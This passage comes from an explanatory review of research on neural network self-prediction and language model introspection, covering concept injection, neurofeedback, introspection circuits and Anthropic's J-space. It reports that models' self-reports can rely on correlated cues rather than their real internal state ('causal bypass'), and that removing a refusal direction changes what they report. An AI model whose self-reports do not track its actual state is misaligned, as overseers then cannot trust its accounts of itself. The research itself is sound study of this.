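Here L_c is the classification loss, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, âᵢ is the network's prediction of it, and n is the number of predicted neurons. The weights w_c and w_s set how much each task counts.

Training can reduce the second term either by improving the predictions or by changing the activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 2 on the other half, and the output that predicts it has no information about which value will occur. The best prediction is then 1, which gives a squared error of 1. If training narrows the neuron's two values to 0.5 and 1.5, the error falls to 0.25, although the prediction is still 1.

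### Effects on complexity and accuracy

Premakumar and colleagues used three tasks and trained each version of each network ten times.

| Task | Network | What it predicted | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | One hidden layer of 64 to 512 neurons | The hidden layer | Small, except for some failures in the two smallest networks |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 with an added hidden layer of 2,000 neurons | The added layer and its input | No improvement |
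| Film reviews (IMDB) | Word embeddings and a hidden layer of 128 neurons | The hidden layer | Slight improvement |

After training, they deleted the self-prediction outputs so that the networks they compared had the same structure. They then measured complexity in two ways. The first was the spread of the weights in the final layer, since a narrower spread means that more weights are close to zero. The second was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which estimates how many parameters a solution effectively depends on, based on how the loss behaves near the trained weights.

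Self-prediction lowered both the RLCT and the spread of weights in all three tasks. Emphasizing self-prediction more lowered the RLCT further, except in the digit networks that failed to learn their main task. It also reduced the spread of weights further for film reviews and mostly for digits, but not for photographs.

The direction of these effects is clearer than their size, which Premakumar and colleagues show only in graphs. The RLCT is also hard to estimate. They chose the estimation settings partly by judging the shape of loss curves. A standard check on the sampling gave relatively low values, which they attribute to a fixed step size.

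The failures occurred in digit networks with 64 or 128 hidden neurons when self-prediction had a weight of 20 or 50. Accuracy dropped sharply, presumably because the auxiliary task interfered with learning the digits. A hidden layer whose activations never changed would be perfectly predictable, but it would carry no information about the digit in the image.

### Smaller activations or simpler ones

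A reader of the researchers' online post about this work, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, suggested that the network might always predict zero while training pushes its activations towards zero. Self-prediction would then amount to activation regularization, a penalty on large activations, and the network would not be modelling itself. The researchers replied that they would add a comparison with such a penalty to their plans.

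That comparison matters for the bandwidth argument because dividing every activation by ten would cut the squared error a hundredfold without reducing the number of active features. A later layer could restore the original values by multiplying by ten, so a description of the state would have to be just as long unless noise drowned out the smaller values.

The narrower spread of weights is some evidence against pure shrinkage, because smaller activations would normally need larger weights to produce the same class scores. But accuracy depends only on which score is highest, so the scores could have shrunk too.

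The network could also predict its activations by copying them. The final layer reads the hidden layer directly, so an identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) would reproduce every activation with zero error. Nothing would then reward simpler activations. According to the post, the weights moved towards the identity matrix but never reached it, which the researchers take as evidence that the network did not merely copy its activations.

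This evidence is weaker than it looks, because weights can differ from the identity matrix and still give perfect predictions. For example, if two neurons always have equal activations, predicting each as the average of the two is perfect, even though all four weights are 0.5. The remaining difference from the identity matrix might likewise affect only combinations of activations that never occur. Measuring the remaining prediction error would be a better test.

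The design also avoids the central constraint of the bandwidth argument. A hidden layer of 512 neurons had 512 additional outputs for its self-prediction, so the prediction did not have to share space with the state it predicted.

### Learning from changes to its own parts

Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, studied a different kind of self-prediction. In his method, self-interventional learning, a system switches off some of its own components, records how its output changes, and fits a model that predicts the effects of changes it has not yet tried. Premakumar and colleagues' networks, by contrast, had to predict what was happening on the current input.

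Tomaszewski built a circuit of 24 components whose roles he knew but the learner did not. He measured the effect of a removal, C, as the average squared change in the circuit's output probability, divided by the output's normal variance. The interaction between components i and j is then

J = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j)

Some invented numbers show what J detects.

| Relation between the two components | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both | J |
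|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Redundant (either is enough) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Complementary (both are necessary) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

In the first experiment, the learner tried all 24 single removals, 56 pairs and eight substitutions of one component for another. Across 20 versions of the circuit, it got the sign of the interaction right for 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but for only 18% of complementary pairs. It also ranked the critical components perfectly, but so did simpler methods, such as comparing weight sizes.

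A second experiment varied how many pairs the learner could try. As the number rose from 4 to 56, the average error on untried pairs fell from 0.034 to 0.015, and the correlation between the predicted and true rankings rose from 0.63 to 0.88. A rule for choosing informative pairs did no better than random choice.

The third experiment tested whether the predictions were useful. The system had to choose which of six pairs could be switched off with the least effect, and Tomaszewski scored each choice from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Random choices averaged 0.38 and choices based on the self-model averaged 0.26. Adding the effects of switching off each member of a pair alone gave 0.29, which was not significantly worse than the self-model. The self-model did much better than addition when redundancy mattered (0.01 against 0.33), but much worse on ordinary pairs (0.21 against 0.01).

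Tomaszewski also used a related method to decide which parts of an image classifier to duplicate as protection against damage. On pictures of clothing, the damaged classifier was about half a percentage point more accurate when parts were chosen by learned predictions than when candidates were tested directly with the same budget. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 0.03 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

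In the second and third experiments, the self-model was a separate regression program that received the results of the removals. The experiments therefore show that a system's responses to damage contain information the system could learn, but not that a network can hold the resulting model in its own state. Learning the model also did not make the circuit simpler.

Even so, the choice of prediction target matters for the bandwidth argument. Activations change with every input, but the average effect of removing a component stays the same until the network changes. A network could store these average effects in its weights and bring one into its state only when a later layer needed it. The argument's first premise, that a network must hold any model of itself in its state, would then apply only to the effects in use at that moment.

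The length of this kind of description depends on how the parts interact. Twenty-four components form 276 pairs, but if the components' effects add up, 24 numbers are enough to predict the effect of every pair. Most of Tomaszewski's pairs were nearly additive. In the first experiment, adding the individual effects predicted untried pairs with an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the learned self-model. Training a network so that its parts act more independently could therefore shorten a description of its dispositions, but self-interventional learning does not do this by itself.

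### What simplification would buy

The example network has room for roughly 60 active features at once. If its work uses 50 of them, only about ten of those 50 can have active second-order partners. If training reduced the work to 30 active features, all 30 could have active partners at the same width.

The network may lose some content by activating fewer features. With 30 active features instead of 50, the choice of features conveys about 290 fewer bits. If those bits were redundant, the network would gain a fuller self-description without losing useful information. If it needed them to process the text, the self-model would be more complete only because there was less to describe.

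The networks Premakumar and colleagues trained probably had a lot of redundancy. Identifying one of ten digits takes at most 3.3 bits, and the largest digit network had 512 hidden neurons to compute and represent the answer. A language model has to choose among many thousands of tokens and keep information for later ones. The bandwidth argument assumes that most of the network's coordinates are already needed for its task, and these small classifiers provide little evidence about that case.

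Their complexity measures also concern weights, not activations. A layer that copies its input follows a very simple rule, but its state is as detailed as the input. To show that self-prediction reduces the width a network needs, researchers would have to find that it leaves the layer with fewer active features or makes its activations vary along fewer directions.

The predicted layer is also only part of the network, and in the photograph classifier, most of the processing happened before it. Complexity could move into layers that the network doesn't have to predict. The researchers report similar effects in networks that had to predict earlier layers, but that does not show whether the network as a whole became easier to describe.

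### Testing the effect in a large language model

A direct test would find the smallest number of residual stream coordinates the self-model needs to predict a layer to a given accuracy. If self-prediction reduces the demand on width, that number should fall during training without the model getting worse at language. The test would have to measure error relative to how much the activations vary, so that shrinking them doesn't count as success.

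It would also need several comparison models. One would have an ordinary penalty on large activations. Another would predict the activations of a frozen copy of itself. This task is the same size, but the network could not make the target easier to predict by simplifying its own activity. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) considers a rival explanation for the benefits of self-models, that they come merely from added network complexity, and this second model would also help test that explanation.

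Good average performance on language would not show that the model had kept its content, because simplification might remove information the model rarely needs. The test should include uncommon facts and long documents, and it should count active features in the layers that the model does not predict.

Researchers would also have to check that the prediction depends on the state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models to report the activations of individual neurons. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched natural activations. But when the researchers replaced a neuron's value while the model was running, the reports often did not match the new value, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to use other signals that usually correlated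 with the neuron's activation, a problem Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. A self-model with this fault could score well on ordinary text but miss an unusual internal state.

Tang and colleagues took their targets for natural activations from the original model, as in the frozen-copy comparison, so the training did not reward simpler neurons, though it could still change the model. When they trained models to report more neurons or layers without limiting the side effects, the models' next-token predictions moved further from those of the original model. A test of simplification would have to distinguish simplification from this kind of drift.

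Drift also makes it important to compare predictions with both the model's current activations and its original ones. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a language model learned to explain its own behaviour while that behaviour was changing. When at least 70% of the training labels agreed with its current behaviour, its explanations fitted the changed model better than the original. When 60% or less agreed, its explanations fitted neither well.

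Finally, a separate predictor of fixed size could read the same layer before and after training to test whether the model had become simpler. If it had, this predictor should become more accurate too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model has a built-in advantage over other models at explaining its own internals because it already works in its own representational space, so it could outperform an outside predictor without having become simpler.

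## What language models can report about their own activations

By the estimates so far, the example network has room for a few dozen facts about itself, but real models' reports about themselves are patchy. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly listed the intermediate steps it had used when asked to take the square root of 0.64, multiply it by five and round down. When it added 36 and 59, one of the mechanisms behind its answer responded to sums near 92, but its explanation omitted that mechanism and described steps it had not taken. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) cite both cases in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* and ask why a model can report only some of its internal activity.

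### Labelling sentences by the model's own activity

The method adapts neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a running score computed from their own brain activity, for use with language models.

1. Choose a direction in the residual stream at one layer.
2. Run the model on a sentence, average its activation vectors over the tokens, and take the dot product with the chosen direction. The sentence gets the label 1 if the result is above the median and 0 if it is below.
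3. Put many labelled sentences into a chat prompt that describes the labels as scores of the activity in the model's "brain".
4. Add a new sentence and see whether the model considers 0 or 1 the more likely label.

Li, Xiong and colleagues took the sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. They used 600 sentences to find directions and another 600 for the prompts. One direction had a clear meaning because it best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and most had no obvious meaning. They tested four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and three smaller Qwen 2.5 models.

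The main reporting results, shown only in graphs, are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same width as the example, 4,096. Accuracy rose with the number of labelled sentences in the prompt, and it rose fastest for the moral direction. The model reported that direction more accurately than any principal component, and early components more accurately than late ones. An "ideal observer", a linear classifier with direct access to the activations, did much better than the model. Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that the directions a model can report span a space with far fewer dimensions than its activation space.

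It is hard to say how many fewer dimensions the model can report than its activation space contains. The paper gives a range only for a related task, in which the model had to shift its activity along a direction instead of reporting it. Prompts aimed at one of the first 32 principal components moved that component more than they moved the average component. Prompts aimed at the 128th or the 512th did not, which suggests between 32 and 128 controllable dimensions. The experiment also could not have revealed a reportable space as large as the 4,096-dimensional activation space, because 600 averaged vectors vary along at most 599 directions, about 15% of that total.

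The classifier's success shows that the state contained the answer, so the gap between the model and the ideal observer doesn't point to a lack of width either. The model had a harder task because it had to infer from the labels which direction they came from. With at most 600 labelled sentences and 4,096 coordinates, many different directions would fit the same labels. A learner with so few examples would tend to do best on the directions along which the sentences differ most, which matches the results.

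Principal components are also poorly suited to testing a network that uses superposition, because each one is usually a mixture of many features, and a model that can report the features may not use the mixture. Li, Xiong and colleagues suggest trying directions from sparse autoencoders, which would be a fairer test.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, applied the method to something closer to a summary fact. They asked Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions that came with a false suggestion, such as that the capital of France is New York, and measured how strongly the activations represented each competing answer. To do this, they inserted each activation vector into a separate run of the model, in place of one word in a neutral sentence, and checked whether the model then named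 that answer. They averaged the results over all layers and all generated tokens to get one score per answer.

After seeing labelled examples, the models often predicted well above chance how dominant their own competing answers were. Even a narrow network could represent a summary of this kind. But the models had also written out their reasoning before answering, and they may have inferred from that text which answer was dominant.

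### Whether the text gives the answer away

The moral direction has the same weakness. If the prompt labels sentences about helping strangers 1 and sentences about theft 0, anyone who reads it can label the next sentence without access to the model's activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires privileged access, which means that the model can recover a quantity because its internal state encodes it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output cannot.

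They raised this objection to the tasks in which Li, Xiong and colleagues asked models to control their activity. A model told to imitate the sentences labelled 1 can write something kind, which will move its activations in the moral direction as a side effect. Even when the experimenters chose the sentence, the model could have been planning to write something kind, and that plan could have shifted its activations.

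In the stricter design, the model had to output the same sentence 50 times. After each turn it received a score, and it was told nothing about the score except to maximise it. In one condition the score rewarded activations in one direction, such as positive sentiment, and in another it rewarded the opposite. In a third the score was random. Someone reading the conversation would see a repeated sentence and a series of numbers, and couldn't tell from them what the score measured.

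Aoki and colleagues tested this with four models, three datasets and five layers, measuring both the activations and the model's own judgement of the sentence. Of the 120 combinations, 45 showed a significant difference in the right direction. More than half of those came from one dataset, and the results varied widely between models. All the effects were small, with those for activations under half a standard deviation. In the results they plot for one layer, both measures drifted upwards regardless of the score's direction.

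The earlier evidence for control is weaker than it seemed. The test is weaker evidence about reporting, because a network might be able to read a signal that it cannot adjust, just as a person can notice an itch without being able to stop it. Nobody repeated the reporting task under the stricter standard. A simple check would be to give the same labelled sentences to an unrelated model. If it predicted the labels just as well, the original model's success would not show that it was using its own activations. Li, Xiong and colleagues say they don't claim that neurofeedback reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

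### Adding a concept to the activations

Concept injection avoids this problem by keeping the text fixed and changing the activations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

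Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. To succeed, it had to report the injection before mentioning the concept and then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one, though the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

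An injected vector might simply make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also claim to detect a thought because that lets it talk about the injected concept. But its detection rate was still 18% when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Random vectors worked less well than concept vectors. Even when they were much larger, they led the model to report an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

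In another experiment, he injected a word at the same token positions as an unrelated sentence. Depending on the question, the models repeated the sentence or named the injected word, and all of them did this well above chance. The same vectors therefore contained both the word and the sentence, and later layers could retrieve either one.

Most trials failed, though, and even a success conveyed only 5.6 bits, enough to pick one word from a list of 50. If a fifth of the trials succeed and the failures convey nothing, the average is about 1.1 bits per trial.

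| Report | Most it could convey |
|---|---|
| One of two labels | 1 bit |
| One of nine injected concepts | 3.2 bits |
| One of 50 injected concepts | 5.6 bits |
| The 62 active features in the example | about 950 bits |

The first three figures follow from the questions the researchers asked. Even a model with a rich description of its own state could not have conveyed it in any of these tests, so the small answers do not measure how rich its self-model is.

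### Detection without identification

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but only 30 Qwen trials and 50 Llama trials tested this. Success depended heavily on the layer that received the injection.

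| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4 to 54% | 1 to 14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 to 32% | 1 to 13% |

These percentages leave out incoherent answers, which strong injections often produced. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" about 75% of the time. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words with no apparent relation to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is.

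Three further experiments support this separation between noticing an injection and naming the concept. In the first, replacing "Ok." in the model's earlier turn with the injected word ("Bread.") helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection. In the second, stopping the injection before Qwen began to answer barely changed how often it reported an injection, but for injections at later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. In the third, Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and its correct ones came later, after up to 43 words on average.

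The yes-bias is a bigger problem here than in Lindsey's experiment. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at layer 30, one of the best for Qwen, under a strong injection Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the real question, so Lederman and Mahowald think the effect is genuine at such layers. But the raw detection rates probably include some general readiness to agree with strange claims.

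A general alarm needs only one direction, so it takes up almost none of the network's width. If this account is right, the models' reports contain little information about the concept because the alarm doesn't encode it, even though the injected vector is in the residual stream.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more content in the reports of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected one of nine concepts into an earlier part of the conversation, stopped the injection, and asked the model to choose the concept from a list. With the best of 24 prompts, the answers conveyed 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about which concept was injected. The model identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

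Lederman and Mahowald accept that the effects of the injection persist, but they doubt that this shows recognition. An injection makes the concept's word more likely, so a model could pick that word from a list without registering anything about its own state. The impulse to say "love" raised the same problem.

### Evidence carriers and gates

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the circuit behind these reports in Gemma 3 27B. It used 500 concepts, along with transcoders, which break up an MLP layer's computation into a large set of features. It found two kinds of feature that matter for detection.

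Gates are in later layers and push the model towards answering "no". The most important one is strongly active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. Resetting the top 200 gates to their no-injection values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. When there was no injection, giving these gates the values they have during one made the model report an injection in up to 25% of trials.

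**Evidence carriers** are mostly in the layers just after the injection, and they reduce the gates' activity. Each responds to particular directions. Some are specific to a subject, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to interjections and changes of topic. Removing the top-ranked few, out of hundreds of thousands, has only a modest effect on detection. Removing all the carriers for the main gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

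The circuit uses a few hundred gates to compress evidence from hundreds of thousands of features into a yes or a no. Naming the concept depends on other parts of the network. Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of the detections, but it only lowered the model's success at naming the concept from 58% to 46% when the researchers began its answer with a statement that it had detected a thought.

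These results also count against the simplest version of the yes-bias explanation, in which some concept vectors happen to point along a single "yes" direction. If that were true, for any two concept vectors A and B, adding A − B and adding B − A could not both trigger a report. For pairs of easily detected concepts, both did 23% of the time.

### More reporting at the same width

Several small changes to networks greatly improved their ability to report their own states. If width were what prevented such reports, a small change to the same network should not help much. The first two rows of the table come from Macar and colleagues, the third from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, and the last from *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025).

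| Change | Model | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal direction | Gemma 3 27B | From 10.8% to 63.8% | From 0% to 7.3% |
| Adding one trained vector | Gemma 3 27B | Up by 75 points | 0% |
| Describing in the prompt how introspection could work | Qwen 32B | From 0.3% to 39.9% | Up by 0.6 points |
| Fine-tuning the weights | Qwen 2.5 32B | From 7.9% to 95.5% | 0% |

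Macar and colleagues write their two gains as +53% and +75%. The first is a difference in percentage points, as the two rates show, and amounts to nearly a sixfold increase. The second also appears to be in percentage points, though they don't give its starting rate in the same place.

Macar and colleagues suspected that training a chat model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts. When they removed the refusal direction, through which the model declines requests, it reported more about its activations, even though the removal left the residual stream with one fewer dimension.

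The trained vector is the same on every trial, so it can't carry information about whether the researchers injected a concept, or which one. It must work by changing how the network uses information it already has. The researchers trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others, and the share of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept rose by 55 percentage points.

The prompt that helped Qwen did not change the weights, and its text was the same with or without an injection. A document of this kind also raised the information in the model's choices among the nine concepts from 0.61 to 1.05 bits under one of the prompts. Before the prompt was changed, the middle layers already showed signs of detection, but the final layers weakened them. Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in trials where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the odds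 of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

Ordinary training has a similar effect. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, which was not trained as a chat assistant, reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. The chat version has the same width and produced no false alarms. Among the copies of OLMo 3.1 32B released from each stage of training, the first to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one came after direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

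Fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the knowledge was already there, because it can build new circuits, but it shows just as clearly that the network was wide enough. After this training, Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school-level arithmetic problems fell from 83% to 13%, which could mean that the new ability displaced old ones. But when Fonseca Rivera and Africa scaled the weight changes down by 10%, the score recovered to 33% with no loss in detection, and Qwen models lost much less in the first place. The drop therefore looks more like damage from overly aggressive training than a lack of room.

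Width therefore did not prevent these models from reporting a single injected concept. The same may not hold for identifying the concept. With the refusal direction removed, Gemma reported 64% of injections but correctly named the concept in only 24% of trials. Some of the increase in detection may also come from a greater tendency to answer yes, since false alarms increased too.

### One strong concept and many weak ones

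Detecting one strong concept also requires little width. Suppose we inject a concept four times as strong as an ordinary feature into the example network. With 1,000 ordinary features active, the typical interference is 0.49, and the highest reading among a million other features is below 3. The injected concept would have a reading of about 4, so it would almost always stand out, even though the network could not read its full list of active features with that many active.

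Weaker injections are much harder to report. The fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B detected more than 90% of injections at twice the concept vector's natural size, but almost none below natural size. An inventory of active features would have to include many features at ordinary strength, and none of these experiments tested whether a model can report them.

No published study appears to have tested how a model's reports degrade as more concepts are injected at once. Macar and colleagues came close when they injected the difference between two concept vectors, but they recorded only whether the model detected an injection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that one linear readout per concept would be enough to identify many concepts, but they injected only one vector per trial.

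The experiment could begin with 50 concepts that the model can already identify one at a time. Researchers would inject 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of them at the same layer and tokens, and ask the model to pick them from the full list. Correctly naming all 16 would convey about 42 bits of information, compared with 5.6 for one.

Interference grows with the square of a feature's strength, so injecting 16 concepts at four times ordinary strength would cause as much interference as 256 ordinary features, and the model would probably stop responding to the question. Researchers could hold interference constant by injecting one concept at strength 4, four at strength 2 or 16 at strength 1. To separate the effect of the number of concepts from the effect of their weakness, they would also have to inject single concepts at each of these strengths.

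The formula for the load limit gives a rough prediction of what width alone would allow. If later layers only have to read the 50 listed concepts, and 16 of them are active, the total load can reach about 150 at a width of 4,096. With 50 ordinary features also active, the load would be 66, so a network limited only by its width should report all 16 concepts. If it can name only three or four, something other than width is limiting it. The prediction assumes that each concept is a single feature with a random direction, which is unlikely to be exactly true, so a failure at 16 concepts would be weaker evidence of another limit than a failure at three.

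Researchers should also ask about one concept at a time, in separate runs with the same injection. If a model answers correctly every time it is asked about a single concept, such as whether bread was injected, but cannot list all the concepts, then the state held the information and the difficulty lay in producing the list. A linear classifier trained on the activations would provide a comparison, like the ideal observer in the neurofeedback study. It would show whether the concepts were still readable in later layers, but not whether the model used them.

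Finally, the test should cover models of different widths. The load limit is proportional to width, so if width is the constraint, a model twice as wide should be able to report concepts under about twice the total load. Larger models differ in many other ways, so they would probably improve somewhat anyway. But if narrow and wide models all stopped at the same small number of concepts, the limit would more likely be a later stage that selects what the model can put into words, such as the J-space.

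## The small set of concepts a model is ready to voice

At any moment, a model's state contains much more than the model could put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to find the part that is ready for words, which they call the J-space. They tested the method mainly on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found about 25 word-linked directions active at a time, a number that can be compared with the limits calculated for the example network.

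### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose a small change to the residual stream in a middle layer makes the model slightly more likely to output "orange" a few words later. The direction of that change then has some connection with oranges, at least in that text. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds a direction like this for every token the model can produce.

1. Choose a text, a layer and a token position. Calculate how a tiny change in each coordinate of the state there would change each coordinate of the final layer's state, at the same position and at every later one. At width d, each result is a d-by-d table called a Jacobian.
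2. Average these tables over token positions and 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix, J, for the layer.
3. Multiply J by W, the fixed matrix that converts the final state into a score for each token. Each row of WJ is the J-lens direction for one token. Of all directions in the chosen layer, it does the most, on average, to raise that token's score now or later.

To read a state, researchers take its dot product with every J-lens direction and rank the tokens by the results.

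The averaging is necessary because a concept has different effects in different texts. A nudge towards France might mostly raise the score of "Paris" in a sentence about capitals and of "cheese" in a sentence about food. Over many texts, the most consistent effect should be on "France" itself. However, the lens replaces all the later layers with one fixed linear map, so it can miss effects that depend on the context.

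In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens readout. When they replaced the state's component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal one along "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

### Superposition, not a small subspace

The models have more tokens than coordinates, so the J-lens directions must overlap, and together they may be able to produce any state. The J-space is the set of states that are weighted sums of at most k J-lens directions, with no negative weights. The limit on the number of directions keeps the J-space small. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k at 25 or less.

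The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane show the effect of this limit. If k is 1, the J-space is three half-lines from the origin, which cover almost none of the plane. If k is 2, the same three directions give the whole plane, because every point lies between two of them.

The J-space is a case of superposition rather than a low-dimensional subspace, whose states would all lie along the same few dimensions. In the layers where the J-space matters, the J-lens directions spread over most of the dimensions of the residual stream, so reportable concepts share the full width with everything else instead of occupying a small block of coordinates.

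### How much the J-space holds

To count the active directions, Gurnee and colleagues approximated each state with more and more J-lens directions. They stopped when adding another improved the approximation no more than adding a random direction would. They also gave the model lists of 80 words and, after each word, checked which words from the list ranked in the top 25 of the readout.

| Measurement | Result |
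|---|---|
| J-lens directions active at once | About 25 (median) |
| Share of the variation in activations they explain, beyond random directions | Never more than 10% |
| Layers with meaningful content | From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model |
| Unrelated list words present across those layers | About 6 |
| Unrelated list words present in a single layer | 1 or 2 |
| Related list words present across those layers | Nearly all 80 |

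In the last row, most of the words appeared in the readout after the model had read only the first few. The readout therefore included words the model had not yet reached, so the row doesn't mean that the model was holding 80 separate items. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category, such as animals, through the many words that belong to it. When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

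The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, in which specialised brain processes share information through a small common workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they point out that 25 is high compared with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. They suspect the method inflates the count because several tokens can describe one object or scene. They suggest that the J-space may hold a single "state of mind" instead of dozens of independent contents, and they read the list results as support for this.

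The count could also be too low. The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so it has none for a concept such as "prompt injection" and shows "prompt" and "injection" separately. Other concepts may have no close match among the tokens. In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two colleagues argue that for this reason the lens may cover only part of the model's workspace, and that counts based on it may underestimate the workspace's capacity.

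Both objections are reasonable, so 25 is best read as a count of directions rather than ideas. The boundary layers are uncertain too. In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack reportable content or the lens fails to detect it. In the last few layers, the readouts mostly show the next token.

### What the rest of the state can do

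The model also uses the remaining 90% or more of the variation. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens directions with features from sparse autoencoders and found that only a small fraction of the features aligned with the J-space. Most of the others were low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping.

For each concept, they also measured the model's average response to a request to talk about it, then split that response into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. They swapped each part for the corresponding part of another concept, at equal strength, and checked whether the model named the new concept. In a second experiment, the concept was an unstated step in answering a question, such as "spider" when the question asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The inside part accounted for about 10 to 15% of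 the variance in that experiment.

| What they swapped | New concept among the model's top five answers | Answer to the two-step question changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the relevant J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the outside part mostly works by causing later layers to put the concept into the J-space. A state can therefore contain a lot of information about a concept that the model can't directly report.

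The model can still use such information. To break lines at a consistent width, it has to track how many characters each line contains. When it continued a passage, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65, but the same replacement did not affect where the model broke its lines.

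A self-related quantity could work the same way. The entropy signal in Gemma, for instance, affects which token the model picks next, but there is no sign that the model can report it. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't represent that state.

The researchers tested the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position. They left in place the directions for words the model was about to output, so the test would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words. The strongest version removed directions across the widest range of layers.

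- Accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero.
- Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected.
- Summaries, translation and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed.
- School-level arithmetic problems suffered much less when the model could write out its steps.

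The last result suggests that written text can partly replace the J-space, so a limit on the J-space does not set a fixed limit on what a model can work out about itself over many tokens.

Removing the J-space also made the models' descriptions of their own experience more mechanical, though still fluent. It had the same effect on their descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone who had been out of touch for years. The J-space therefore seems to support experiential language in general, and the experiment gives no evidence of a separate store of facts about the model itself.

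### Signs of self-monitoring

Some J-space contents look like self-description. When the model had to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence, the readout included "orange", "thinking" and "focused". The last two words describe what the model is doing with the concept of an orange, roughly as a second-order feature would. Gurnee and colleagues say that such explicit cases are not the norm, so most of the 25 active directions probably represent the subject matter.

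Researchers compared a base model with the same model after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They found more signs of self-monitoring in the post-trained model.

In role play, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the token that opens the assistant's turn. They did not in the base model, or when the finished model was instructed to be Claude. But the role-play instructions name the character, so the model could have produced these words from the text without monitoring anything inside itself.

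Another test made the model act against its own preferences. The researchers first asked it to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. In a new conversation, they wrote the start of its answer so that it committed to the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" was then much stronger in the readout than it was in the base model, after a factual error, or after an option the model preferred.

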